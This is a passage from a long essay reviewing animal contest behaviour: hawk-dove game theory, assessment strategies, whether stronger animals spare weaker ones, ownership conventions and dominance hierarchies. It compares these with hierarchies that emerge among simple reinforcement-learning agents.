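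Evidence from animals is mixed. *Effect of variation in objective resource value on extreme male combat*, a study of a parasitic wasp, links fights that end in severe injury or death to species in which a male can expect few later matings, as Enquist and Leimar predicted. *Lethal Male Combat of Anastatus japonicus*, a study of a related wasp, reports that fights were more frequent when opponents differed in fighting ability. The simple model predicts the opposite, but the extra fights could have come either from weaker males no longer yielding or from stronger males attacking more often. Svensson, Lehtonen and Wong (2012), in *A High Aggression Strategy for Smaller Males*, found that smaller nest-holding desert gobies attacked intruders sooner and harder than larger nest-holders did. The intruder's size made no difference, which suggests a fixed habit more than an assessment of each rival.

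The ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* is also an exception to the desperado effect. When a colony loses its queen, it raises a few replacement queens, of which only one survives. The later-born queens usually do not fight the first-born, even when experimenters have removed one of her mandibles, and the workers eventually kill them. Cronin and Monnin explain this by relatedness. A queen that yields still passes on genes through her sister, whereas a fight might kill both. For evenly matched full sisters, yielding is better if the chance that a fight kills both exceeds one in seven. The explanation does not apply to unrelated rivals, because the loser gains nothing from the winner's survival.

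### Meeting the same rival again

Animals in a group meet repeatedly, so a weaker one might be able to make others worse off for exploiting it. Hall and colleagues tested this with a hawk-dove game of 1,000 rounds between the same two animals, with each round counting 0.995 times as much as the one before. The prize was worth 1. A fight took 0.1 from the winner's payoff and 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2 from the loser's, depending on the version of the game. They ran a tournament among sixteen strategies, seven of which used knowledge of p.

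Only one strategy was evolutionarily stable by itself at all three costs. An animal using it shares as long as its rival does and answers fighting with fighting, but only if both sides can expect to gain something from a fight. If fighting would earn the animal more than half the prize, it always fights. If only one side can expect to gain from a fight, that side presses and the other yields, and if neither can, the stronger presses and the weaker yields. The values of p at which two such animals share, keep fighting or form a dominance relationship follow from the payoffs:

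| Cost of losing a fight | They share | They keep fighting | The stronger dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | p below 0.64 | p from 0.64 to 0.82 | p above 0.82 |
| 0.6 | p below 0.60 | never | p above 0.60 |
| 1.2 | never | never | always |

Greater losses from fighting bring more peace here but leave the weaker side worse off. Its only means of pressure is to fight back, and it has no reason to do so once it would lose more by fighting than by yielding. Sharing survives only between animals of similar strength that would lose less by fighting than by yielding. By the same rule, no pair would share at the five-to-one loss from fighting in the running example.

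Hall and colleagues then made the animals learn p by fighting instead of knowing it from the start. Animals did well if they fought for a while, estimated p from the results and then settled down. The fighting lasted longest when p was close to a value at which the best behaviour changed. Animals also did better if they started somewhat overconfident, as if they had already won several fights, because a strong animal could otherwise give up after an unlucky early loss. Q-learning agents face the same risk, as the earlier example of one lost fight showed.

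One result in this version of the game is more favourable to the weak. A strategy called Grim shares until its rival fights, then fights in every later round. In a population of Grim players everyone shares, and a strong newcomer that starts fighting to test its strength will probably end up with less than if it had shared. But this deterrent depends on the weaker side continuing to fight at a loss. Animals that always share can also drift into a population of Grim players, just as Mice can drift in among Retaliators.

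### A model fitted to mice

Shuvaev, Amelchenko and colleagues (2023), in *A normative theory of social conflict*, compared a model of this type with the behaviour of 134 male mice. They housed pairs of similar weight on either side of a perforated partition and removed it for ten minutes a day. Most mice attacked at first, but within two or three days most pairs had a winner and a loser. From then on, each loser met an unfamiliar winner every day. Some mice did this for 20 days, then met opponents of their own status (winners against winners, losers against losers) and formed new dominance relationships.

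In the model, each mouse attacks or defends. If both attack, the stronger is more likely to win. If only one attacks, it always wins and the defender takes a small penalty. For most parameter values, the best policy was to attack any rival of equal or lower strength. Shuvaev and colleagues then looked for the payoffs that best matched the mice's behavior. With a win set at 1, losing a fight was worth about −3 and being attacked while defending about −0.3. With these payoffs, a mouse facing an attacker does better by fighting if its chance of winning is above 0.68. The threshold would be 0.75 if defending carried no penalty.

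The mice behaved as if they updated an estimate of their own and their rival's strength after each encounter. A model built on this assumption predicted their choices better than one in which each mouse learned the values of attacking and defending from its rewards. A mouse's own weight helped predict its initial confidence, but its rival's weight seemed to matter little, and it judged the rival mainly by what the rival did.

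The payoffs were inferred from the mice's behaviour, not measured directly, and the model includes no reason for a winner to spare a loser. Still, the daily encounters are evidence against the idea that submission leads to gentler treatment. After the first few days, the losers almost always defended themselves without fighting back, but the winners kept attacking them.

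## Whom animals spare and whom they kill

The losing mice in the experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues could not leave the cage, but a wild animal can usually get away. If a weaker animal comes through an encounter unhurt, the stronger one may have held back or the weaker one may have left, and an observer who only counts injuries can't tell which. Noting which animal breaks off the encounter, and what happens when the weaker one can't escape, helps to distinguish the two.

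### Stags and spiders

Red deer stags compete for groups of females every autumn. Two rivals often begin by taking turns roaring, and may then walk side by side before either lowers its antlers. Roaring alone settles about half of these disputes, according to fieldwork cited in *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*.

The remaining fights are dangerous. In *The Functions of Antlers*, Clutton-Brock (1982) reports that up to 6% of rutting stags on the Scottish island of Rhum were permanently injured each year, and about a quarter showed some damage, including broken antlers. In two Russian samples, the rut accounted for 13% and 29% of all adult male deaths. Among moose in Poland, fights killed about 4% of bulls a year, so a bull that rutted for ten years would have roughly a one in three chance of dying in a fight. Fights can also injure the winner, so even a strong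 stag has a reason to settle a contest by roaring.

Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues (1979), in *The logical stag*, found that stags tended to avoid fighting rivals they were unlikely to beat, so the weaker stag was the one that held back. Competing male fallow deer walk in parallel, and biologists had assumed that the walk lets both males show their quality. *Is the parallel walk between competing male fallow deer, Dama dama* reports that the male that went on to lose was more often the one that started the walk, perhaps because it let him get out of a fight without losing rank.

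Researchers have also played recorded roars to wild stags. In *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency*, the pitch of a roar made no clear difference to how they responded. In earlier playbacks, stags responded more strongly to roars with the low resonances of a large body. A stag therefore reacts less to a rival that sounds small. This need not be leniency, because a small rival is less of a threat to his hold on the females, so he has less to gain by driving it off.

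A better test is to weaken an animal and see whether its rivals hold back. When researchers cut off large parts of a stag's antlers, it fell in rank and other stags challenged it more. Clutton-Brock expected rivals to be quick to attack a disarmed opponent. In another experiment, a researcher removed the antlers of every stag in a group, and the ranks stayed the same. Losing antlers seems to lead to more attacks mainly when the other stags still have theirs.

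Early in a dispute over a web, funnel-web spiders shake it, which reveals any difference in mass, and the lighter spider retreats. Maynard Smith recounts that a small lead weight glued to a spider's back could turn a likely loser into a winner. The weight presumably added little to the spider's strength. Either the rival felt a heavy opponent and left, or the weighted spider felt heavier itself and stayed longer.

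In both versions, the contest ends because one spider decides to leave. In encounters that researchers staged at natural webs, much smaller intruders tended to retreat immediately. Much heavier spiders tended to go straight to threats and physical contact rather than spare their opponents.

### Why unequal fights are short

The two explanations of the lead weight correspond to two ways of deciding when to quit. In self-assessment, an animal considers only its own condition and stays until it can bear no more exertion or injury. In mutual assessment, it also gathers information about its rival and leaves once it judges itself the weaker. Mutual assessment therefore lets a weak animal leave early, with little exertion or injury, instead of reaching its limit every time it loses.

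Biologists used to treat the fact that contests are shorter between more unequal rivals as proof of mutual assessment. Taylor and Elwood showed in 2003 that self-assessment can produce the same pattern, as Weller, Turner and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*. Suppose strength runs from 1 to 10, and every animal gives up after as many minutes as its strength, regardless of its rival. A contest then lasts until the weaker animal gives up. Equal rivals fight for 5.5 minutes on average. If the two differ by 5, the weaker one has a strength between 1 and 5, and the average drops to 3 minutes. If they differ by 9, it is 1 minute. Contests get shorter even though neither animal assesses the other, because a large difference means that one of them must be weak.

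Taylor and Elwood's remedy was to examine winners and losers separately. A further complication is cumulative assessment, in which an animal leaves at its own limit but its rival's blows bring it to that limit sooner. *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies* (Camerlink, Turner and colleagues, 2017) describes how to tell this from mutual assessment by also looking at evenly matched pairs.

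| How the loser decides | Contests with stronger losers are | Contests with stronger winners are | Among matched pairs, contests between stronger animals are |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure self-assessment** | longer | slightly longer, or no different | longer |
| **Cumulative assessment** | longer | shorter | longer |
| **Mutual assessment** | longer | shorter | no different |

According to Camerlink and colleagues, most of the older studies that supported mutual assessment used analyses that could not separate these possibilities. The models in the table all describe when the loser quits, and none includes a decision by the stronger animal to stop. Even clear evidence of mutual assessment would therefore explain only why the weaker animal left.

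In *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, a meta-analysis of 36 species, Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) tested whether animals assess their rivals most carefully when fights are dangerous. They took weapon use in physical fights as a sign of high cost, which put 22 species in the high-cost group and 14 in the low-cost group. For each sample, they calculated how contest length varied with the traits that help an animal win, separately for winners and losers.

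The result was the opposite of the prediction. In the high-cost species, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength made no consistent difference, which is the pattern that self-assessment produces. Of the low-cost species, five fitted self-assessment, five fitted mutual assessment and four fitted neither.

Massote and colleagues suggest that what an animal loses by being defeated matters more than the harm from the fight itself. Where losing means few or no offspring, an animal has to fight whoever it meets, and weapons evolve too. A male damselfly that loses a mating site can find another site or another way to mate, and males of some damselfly species assess their rivals. This explanation fits the desperado effect described earlier, but the meta-analysis did not measure reproductive success, and weapons are only a rough measure of the harm from fighting.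 Results also varied widely between samples, so the average for armed species is a poor guide to any particular one.

An animal may also change its method of assessment during a contest. Killifish use mutual assessment early in a contest and self-assessment once it escalates. Camerlink and colleagues staged two contests for each of 316 young pigs, some against opponents of nearly the same weight and others against opponents more than 20% heavier or lighter. Many contests ended without a fight, most often those between unequal pigs in the second round. Pigs whose only experience was the first contest showed signs of mutual assessment in the second, but only before fighting broke out. Pigs that had several intense fights between the two contests relied on self-assessment throughout the second. So assessing its opponent can help a weak pig avoid a fight, but seems to do little once fighting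 starts.

### Assessment as a way to find the weak

The clearest evidence of mutual assessment in a wild primate comes from geladas, large grassland monkeys in Ethiopia. A leader male lives with up to a dozen females. Bachelor males mate mainly by defeating a leader, and leaders make loud calls that seem to deter them. In *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate* (2017), Benítez, Pappano and colleagues played recorded calls to 20 leaders, 20 bachelors and 20 females. Each animal heard one call from a male judged high-quality by his sound and one from a male judged low-quality. No fight took place, so the animals could not have been reacting to accumulated injuries or exhaustion.

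Bachelors approached the speaker more after a low-quality call, while leaders looked for longer after a high-quality one. Benítez and colleagues had recorded the calls of 11 of the leaders, and those with the best calls responded most strongly to high-quality callers. The response therefore depended on both the listener and the caller, as mutual assessment requires.

The bachelors used the calls to decide which leader to approach, and they picked the male that sounded easier to beat. Judging a rival's strength therefore lets strong animals choose a target as well as letting weak ones leave in time.

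Groups face a similar decision. Banded mongooses live in groups of about 10 to 30 adults that fight their neighbours over food, territory and females. Rayner, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests*, analyzed 633 contests recorded in Uganda over 21 years. They could classify 510 of these from observers' notes, and 230 had turned physical. They measured a group's strength by its number of adult males and counted the group that retreated as the loser.

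Contests turned physical more often when the losing group had many males. An increase of one standard deviation in their number raised the odds of a physical fight by an estimated factor of about 1.7. The number of males in the winning group had no clear effect. If weak groups had recognised strong opponents and withdrawn early, or if strong groups had gone easy on weak ones, physical fights should have become rarer as the winner's strength grew. The data are consistent with at most a slight effect of that kind. But they don't show which side struck first, so some strong groups may have held back.

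Rayner and colleagues think that counting rivals in the moments before a clash may be too hard, whereas a mongoose can learn its own group's strength over months. Chimpanzees, lions and spotted hyenas, however, do count rivals by their calls and approach only if they outnumber them, according to Arbon and Radford (2026), in *Pre-emptive behaviour in a landscape of intergroup conflict*. Animals may use simpler information when they face several opponents. Green, Kelley and Caves (2025), in *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment*, showed male swordtail fish two animated rivals at once. The fish responded mainly to the rivals' average size, not to their own size relative to the rivals.

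### When the weaker animal cannot get away

Weaker animals are mostly less safe when they are trapped, which suggests that restraint by stronger animals is not the main reason they are safe elsewhere. Males of some fig wasps compete for females inside a fig, and a male that loses rarely reproduces, so neither has much reason to leave. They often kill each other with their enlarged jaws. In banded mongooses, most deaths in conflicts between groups seem to occur when one animal becomes separated from its group and several attackers overwhelm it. Rayner and colleagues attribute at least 10% of adult deaths and 20% of infant deaths with known causes to these conflicts.

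Infants can neither fight nor flee, but being harmless does not always protect them, because killing them can benefit the attackers. Banded mongooses raid other groups and kill their young. Greater anis, tropical birds that nest in groups, throw eggs out of a rival group's nest. The rivals then nearly always abandon the nest, as Arbon and Radford report, which leaves the attackers with less competition for food.

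Killings of adults are best documented in chimpanzees. Groups of males enter a neighbouring territory silently and in single file, and move toward the sound of their rivals. *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) compiles five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities. It lists 152 killings, of which observers saw 58, inferred 41 and suspected 53. About two thirds were attacks on members of another community. Males made up 92% of the attackers and 73% of the victims, and attackers outnumbered victims by a median of 8 to 1.

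An attacker has little to fear at such odds. If fighting ability simply adds up, eight chimpanzees against one have a p of 8/9, and only a loss greater than eight times the value of the prize would deter them. In the running example that threshold is 16, while C is only 10. The real threshold is probably higher, because some attackers can hold the victim down while others bite. If ability grew with the square of numbers, as in one simple model of group combat, the loss would have to exceed 128. This arithmetic treats the group as a single fighter. Each member runs only part of the risk but also gets only part of the benefit.

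Chimpanzees can kill because the risk to the attackers is low, but they must also gain something from it. The usual explanation is that each death weakens the neighbours, so the killers' group can take over land and food and perhaps attract females. A rival explanation is that human activity causes abnormal violence, because feeding stations or lost habitat might crowd chimpanzees together. Wilson and colleagues found no relation between killing rates and their measures of human impact, which counts against this rival explanation.

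Chimpanzees approach rivals' calls only when they outnumber the rivals. This is better evidence that they choose outnumbered victims than the 8 to 1 ratio of attackers to victims in killings. Chimpanzees travel in larger parties near their borders anyway, and a victim facing only one or two attackers is more likely to escape. Attackers would therefore tend to outnumber the victims they kill even if they ignored how many rivals they faced.

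Bonobos are the chimpanzee's closest relatives but appear to kill each other much less often. Wilson and colleagues had records from four bonobo communities and found one suspected killing. That may reflect restraint, but bonobos may also seldom find a lone stranger while in a large party, and a count of deaths cannot distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require knowing how bonobos treat a stranger when they could easily kill it and would gain from its death.

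### Candidates for real holding back

The most familiar candidate for restraint among animals is a winner that lets a beaten rival go, like the mule deer buck that does not strike an exposed flank. If the rival is already leaving, the winner probably gives up little or nothing by sparing it, so this is closer to indifference than to restraint. The winner already has the prize. Killing the rival would remove a future competitor, but every other male nearby would share that benefit, while the winner alone would bear the risk and effort of the attack. Chimpanzee raiding parties differ because the killers and their own group get much of the benefit.

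Young animals that play at fighting often handicap themselves. A large puppy may roll onto its back and let a smaller one climb over it, although it could easily win. Weller and colleagues describe one explanation, that play is training for the unexpected. On this view, animals deliberately put themselves in positions where they lose control, so that they learn to recover when mistakes do little harm. The large puppy would then gain practice, and it would lose nothing by letting the other win, since no food or mate is at stake.

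Self-handicapping would count as restraint if winning at play brought some advantage. Young yellow-bellied marmots that win at play tend to rank higher later, but strength alone may explain both. A puppy might also hold back because a partner that always loses would stop playing, in which case it would be giving up an easy win to get more play.

There is little sign that play makes animals gentler in serious contests. Weller and colleagues staged contests between pigs that had play-fought often when young, and between pigs that had rarely done so. In the 19 pairs with a lot of play experience, the severity of the contest depended on the loser's weight in the way self-assessment predicts, which suggests that each pig had learned its own limits. Contests with heavier winners were not milder, though they should have been if winners had gone easier on lighter opponents.

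A weak animal can also survive because it is useful to a stronger one. Honey ants from young colonies raid nearby nests and carry off the brood, which grows up to work for them. The raiders let the brood live but take everything it can produce, as the herder in the first section does with his goats. Gelada leaders feed in large herds with weaker leaders, perhaps partly because the weaker ones are useful. Benítez and colleagues suggest that leaders gather so that bachelors have other males to challenge, which protects a leader as long as he is stronger than those around him.

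The most promising case is a strong animal that shares with a subordinate whose help it needs. Some gelada leaders live with one or more follower males, who often help keep bachelors away. Snyder-Mackler, Alberts and Bergman (2012), in *Concessions of an alpha male?*, found that leaders with followers held their females longer and followers fathered some of the young.

A leader can father more infants by sharing matings with a follower. Suppose his females bear four infants a year, and he would remain leader for three years alone but four with a follower. Alone he fathers 12 infants. With a follower, 16 are born, so he does better as long as the follower fathers fewer than four of them. But each time he lets the follower mate, he gives up an immediate gain he could have had by preventing it. By the definition used here, that is restraint toward a weaker party, even though it benefits the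 leader in the long run.

A leader who lets a follower mate is showing restraint only if he could have stopped him. Biologists have a competing explanation, the tug-of-war model, in which the dominant male would take every mating if he could but cannot watch all the females at once. Followers would father some offspring under either this model or one in which the leader concedes matings, so paternity tests alone cannot show which is right. Comparing places with many bachelors and places with few would be a better test. A leader who was making a concession should share less where bachelors are few and he hardly needs help, while one who could not keep watch would still lose matings to his follower there.

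## Conventions that settle conflicts by ownership or rank

A gelada leader who shares matings gets a follower's help in return. Rivals can also avoid fighting without helping each other or finding out which of them is stronger, if both follow the same rule about who gives way, as drivers do at a traffic light. Such a rule, called a convention, settles a contest by a cue, such as who was there first or who the other party is. A convention can let a weak party keep something that a stronger one could take, but it can also leave the weak party with nothing every time.

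### Following a shared signal

Suppose two equal rivals in the running example (V = 2, C = 10) see the same coin toss. On heads the first fights and the second yields, and on tails they swap. Fighting is the best reply to a rival that yields, and yielding is the best reply to one that fights, so neither can gain by breaking the rule while the other follows it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which each party acts on a signal and does best to follow the rule as long as the others do.

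With the coin, each rival gets 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1 per contest. This is more than the 0.8 average in the hawk-dove game because rivals who use the coin never fight.

According to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a difference between two contestants can settle a contest even if it affects neither the payoffs nor the chance of winning a fight.

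A correlated equilibrium need not be fair. If the first rival always fights and the second always yields, their payoffs are 2 and 0 in every contest. The second rival still can't gain by resisting, since it would average −4, so this rule is a correlated equilibrium, as the coin toss is.

### Ownership as the cue

Under the bourgeois rule, an animal fights if it is the owner and yields if it is the intruder. If every animal follows the rule and is the owner in half its contests, each averages 1 per contest. An animal in this population that always yields averages 0.5, because as an owner it shares what it could have kept. An animal that always fights averages −1, because as an intruder it meets owners that fight back. The bourgeois rule is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

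Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, finds that the rule is stable no matter how rarely a player is the owner, as long as the chance is above zero and C is larger than V. With one plot of land for every ten claimants, a claimant can expect to be the owner in about 9% of its encounters. *Comments on evolution of cooperation* objects that the strategy does not lead to cooperation and is "a very individualistic position". Yee also assumes that everyone has the same chance of owning land. Once particular individuals own the plots, the other nine out of ten claimants yield every time, and Grafen's point about desperate animals applies to them.

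The bourgeois rule can protect a weak animal when it is the owner. If a stronger intruder expects the owner to fight, it does better to leave unless its chance of winning, p, exceeds the threshold (0.83 in the running example). At p = 0.7, the weak owner therefore keeps the whole resource, worth 2. At p = 0.9, the intruder gains by attacking, so ownership no longer protects the owner.

Even below the threshold, the owner has to be ready to fight at a loss. If the intruder attacks at p = 0.7, an owner that resists averages −6.4, while one that gives up gets 0. The owner's losses from this policy therefore stay small only while intruders seldom attack. An intruder that leaves does so because attacking has a poor expected payoff, not out of restraint.

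Aggressive owners and cautious intruders can, however, evolve together. Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, considered owners that differ in their willingness to defend, and thieves that can learn something about how willing each owner is. Selection then favours thieves that avoid dangerous owners, which increases the benefit of being dangerous. Ownership can therefore persist even if defence directly prevents little theft.

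The paradoxical rule reverses the bourgeois rule, so an animal fights as an intruder and yields as an owner. Here "paradoxical" refers to owners yielding to intruders, whatever their strength, whereas earlier it referred to the strong yielding to the weak. The same calculation shows that this rule is also an ESS, although property then changes hands whenever a new intruder arrives. Some biologists call it anti-bourgeois or vagabond, and *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state* (2019) notes that later models can justify it in some cases. According to *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, it is almost nonexistent in nature. The basic game can't explain why, because it treats owners and intruders as interchangeable except for their labels. An explanation needs some real difference between them, such as how much they value the property.

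### Whether animals respect ownership

Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners tend to win contests over a place mainly because they are stronger or value it more. Male speckled wood butterflies, for example, hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor and wait there for females. In an experiment that Leimar and McNamara describe, a researcher netted an owner and released it once another male had moved in. The new owner always won, which looked like a pure convention, but later observations did not confirm this. When an owner left for a while and another male took the patch, the first male usually won it back. Males that had recently met females near a patch also persisted longer in contests.

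Yee describes an unpublished experiment by Larry Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies, whose males wait for females on hilltops. Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in a dark room on its days off. After a couple of weeks, each male chased away every visitor, and the visitors left without much of a fight. When Gilbert released both males on the same day, they fought for many minutes and seriously injured each other. He took this as evidence for the bourgeois rule, since both males were owners. The long fight fits another explanation equally well, which is that two weeks on a good hilltop may have taught each male that it was worth fighting for. A virus killed the butterflies before Gilbert could finish the experiment.

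Strength does not explain every owner's success. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, a review of butterfly contests, lists several species in which owners are larger than intruders, several in which there is no size difference, and one in which owners are smaller. Strength can still limit the advantage of ownership. In *Contests over reproductive resources in female roller beetles*, females competed for balls of food. Owners won 110 of 242 contests, lost 65 and split the ball in 67. Experienced owners did better if they were at least as large as the intruder, so ownership protected small females less, as the theory predicts.

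Some primates come closer to sparing the weak. Dominant male baboons leave food alone if a subordinate male already has it. Dominant long-tailed macaques do the same with food containers that a subordinate can carry, but not with fixed ones. But in both cases the possessor could fight back or run off with the food, so the dominant animal may have little to gain by trying to take it.

Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2020), in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership*, removed both possibilities. They put two chimpanzees or two bonobos in separate rooms on either side of an apparatus. Each ape pushed two wrapped pieces of food along a tube onto trays that either ape could pull in. In the main test, one ape had to wait 45 seconds while the other could reach all four pieces. Across 14 pairs, the apes took their partner's food as readily as their own, and the owner's rank made no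 clear difference. In a similar test of 14 pairs, four-year-old children respected each other's claims.

The apes usually took the food when they could do so without risk, which suggests that possession protects a subordinate ape mostly by making its food hard to take. However, the apes may not have thought that pushing food along a tube made it anyone's property.

### Learning agents that choose whom to visit

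Agents that learn from reward can also develop ownership rules, though in one set of simulations they mostly developed a rule that animals hardly ever follow. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated groups of 20 to 2,000 agents. In each round, every agent visited another, and the host and visitor each played hawk or dove. A hawk earned 1 against a dove and 0 against another hawk, while doves earned amounts in between.

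Each agent learned separately how to behave as a host, how to behave as a visitor and whom to visit. It kept a weight for each option and chose options with probabilities roughly proportional to their weights. After each round, all its weights shrank slightly, by 1% in most runs, and then the weight of the chosen option rose by the payoff. In a group of 20, an agent starts with a weight of 1 for each of the 19 others. If it plays hawk on its first visit and the host plays dove, its chance of visiting the same host next time rises from about 5% to about 10%, but if the host also plays hawk, the chance stays at about 5%.

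When the payoffs were the same for hosts and visitors, the paradoxical rule was by far the most common outcome. Foley and colleagues then made agents visit each other at random, and the two rules emerged equally often. So the paradoxical rule had been more common because agents could choose their partners.

The paradoxical rule, in which hosts play dove and visitors play hawk, emerges because visitors return to hosts that yield. A host that happens to play dove early on attracts more visitors, who learn to play hawk when they visit. Against hawks, the host does best to keep playing dove, so it becomes a hub that yields to every visitor. When one hub visits another, it finds a dove and learns to play hawk as a visitor. It now follows the full rule, and the rest of the population soon learns it too. A host that plays hawk drives visitors away, so agents get less practice at yielding when they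 visit.

This last step needed some random exploration. Without it, populations often got stuck with a few hubs surrounded by agents that always played hawk. The bourgeois rule became common only when the payoffs strongly favoured it.

Both rules are fair if every agent is host and visitor about equally often. In this model, a hub can earn more than any other agent even though it yields to its visitors. In one example from Foley and colleagues, a dove gets 0.2 from an encounter with a hawk, so a hub with 19 visitors would collect 3.8 per round from hosting, while each visitor gets 1. This is possible only because the hub never runs out of whatever the visitors take. If yielding gave a payoff of 0, as in the running example, the hub would get nothing from its visitors.

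Foley and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome could change if territories were scarce and necessary for survival. They infer that animals defend territories because territories are valuable, not just because ownership is a convenient way to avoid fights.

### Rank among animals

When the same individuals meet repeatedly, identity can serve as the cue. Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe recorded which hens pecked which and published the result as a pecking order in 1922. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) reviews the century of research that followed. Biologists now call a pecking order a dominance hierarchy, which consists of all the dominance relationships in a group. Hierarchies contain fewer cycles than chance would produce, so if A dominates B and B dominates C, A usually dominates C.

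Rank depends partly on strength, but also on luck, earlier wins and losses, and the behaviour of other group members. Spotted hyenas and many monkeys inherit rank from their mothers. To the extent that rank depends on luck or birth, it is a convention, much like ownership.

Huang and Wu (2022) show in *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies* that a hierarchy can be stable even among equally strong agents. Their agents play the hawk-dove game and differ only in name. If the higher-ranked agent in each pair fights and the lower-ranked one yields, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. This requires little memory. In a group of six, the top agent can fight everyone and the bottom agent can yield to everyone, while the two in the middle each have to remember only two others. If agents can remember only one other, the ranking with the smallest losses from fighting in groups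 of five or six is despotism, in which all the others yield to one agent and treat each other as equals.

Huang and Wu note that ranks can raise a group's total payoff while making those at the bottom worse off. They suggest that selection may favour groups with a higher total. This argument from group benefit has the weakness described earlier, but once a ranking exists, its stability does not depend on selection between groups.

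Schjelderup-Ebbe wrote that hens ranked below nearly all the others are "thin, restless" and "often pine away". Later reviews found that high rank usually brings more offspring, though this depends partly on how easily subordinates can leave the group.

Accepting a low rank may at least reduce violence. Flack and de Waal (2007) proposed that when a subordinate monkey signals submission in a peaceful moment, the dominant one has less need to test its status by force. This may not be reliable, since winners among the mice described earlier kept attacking losers that had stopped fighting back. *Generous Leaders and Selfish Underdogs* reports that dominant long-tailed macaques provided benefits to others, including non-relatives, while subordinates withheld them. Dominant animals can therefore be generous even in a strict hierarchy, but a monkey that provides a benefit in an experiment might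 still take a subordinate's food.

### Rank among trained agents

Rachum and colleagues tested whether agents that learn only from their own reward would form a hierarchy. Their game, Chicken Coop, has six equally strong agents. In each episode the software divides them into random pairs, and each pair plays one round of Chicken, which has the same structure as the hawk-dove game. An agent sees only its opponent's identifying number. Each agent has its own neural network, which a standard learning algorithm updates after every 512 episodes. As given earlier, if one agent escalates and the other yields, the first gets 5 and the second gets −2. Both get 0 if both yield and −10 if both escalate.

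The 300 trained populations settled into 248 distinct hierarchies. Most of these appeared only once, and none appeared more than three times. Seventeen of the 248 contained cycles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible hierarchies, of which only 720 are free of cycles. If each pair had settled its relationship independently by chance, about 2% of populations would have been free of cycles. In the experiment nearly all were, so what happened in one pair must have affected others, possibly because each agent uses the same network against every opponent. If an agent is rewarded for escalating against one opponent, it may become more likely to escalate against the rest.

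Chance seems to have determined each agent's rank. If each of the 17 hierarchies with cycles appeared in only one population, the other 283 populations produced 231 different rank orders, close to the 234 or so expected from 283 random draws from the 720 possible orders.

To test whether the hierarchies depended on identity, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They trained ten populations at each of eleven levels of accuracy, from always random to always correct. The more reliably agents could identify their opponents, the more the two agents in a pair differed in aggressiveness, so the convention did depend on identity.

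Another experiment tested whether a hierarchy could outlast the agents that formed it. Rachum and colleagues moved some agents from a trained population into a new one and filled the remaining places with untrained agents. With two experienced agents and four new ones, a median of 80% of the relationships among the new agents matched those in the original population, compared with 50% expected by chance. The new agents thus tended to take over the ranks that belonged to their numbers, even though the experienced agents took no part in encounters between two new ones. The experienced agents escalated against some numbers and yielded to others, which may have taught each new agent how aggressive to be in general.

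Rachum and colleagues also found that agents, like hens, tended to keep their rank. In groups of twelve, both agents and mice were least likely to form cycles at the top and bottom of the hierarchy. The comparison with mice is weak evidence, though, because they chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to mice. They used only one learning algorithm, and in preliminary runs with higher learning rates, agents sometimes changed rank after holding one for a while.

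### What a low rank costs

The top agent's only advantage in Chicken Coop is that the others have learned to yield to it. It is no stronger than they are. If the top agent always escalates, a subordinate gets −10 for escalating and −2 for yielding. The subordinate would do better by escalating only if the top agent yielded in more than 8 out of 13 encounters.

The table shows the average payoff per encounter in a group of six without cycles. The last two rows are for groups without ranks.

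| | Running example | Chicken Coop |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominates all 5 others** | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| **Dominates 4** | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| **Dominates 3** | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| **Dominates 2** | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Dominates 1** | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| **Dominates none** | 0 | −2.0 |
| **Average across the six** | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| **No ranks, each escalates at random** | 0.8 | −0.77 |
| **No ranks, all yield** | 1.0 | 0 |

With the payoffs of the running example, a hierarchy leaves the two lowest agents worse off than if everyone escalated at random. In Chicken Coop, only the lowest agent is worse off than under random escalation, because clashes reduce payoffs so much there. But the two lowest would both be better off if everyone yielded.

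The payoffs in Chicken Coop also favour unequal outcomes. An encounter in which one agent escalates and the other yields is worth 3 to the pair, while mutual yielding is worth 0. In the running example, both outcomes are worth 2. Mutual yielding is unstable in both games, so agents might well form ranks in the running example too. The experiment doesn't show this, however, because mutual yielding in Chicken Coop would have reduced the pair's total.

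Taking turns would have been both fair and efficient, with an average of 1.5 for every agent, but the agents could not learn to do this because they had no information about earlier rounds. Even with identity as the only cue, they could have shared the benefits more evenly if each had dominated two or three of the others, for averages of 0.8 or 2.2. That arrangement requires cycles of dominance, which the agents rarely formed. Their hierarchies were usually linear, resembling those of animals, and a linear hierarchy leaves one agent yielding to all the others.

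*Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) trained agents to push a box together and measured how strongly each agent's actions depended on the others. A hierarchy based on this dependence shows which agents influence others, but it does not settle who gets a contested prize.

### Going straight or stepping aside

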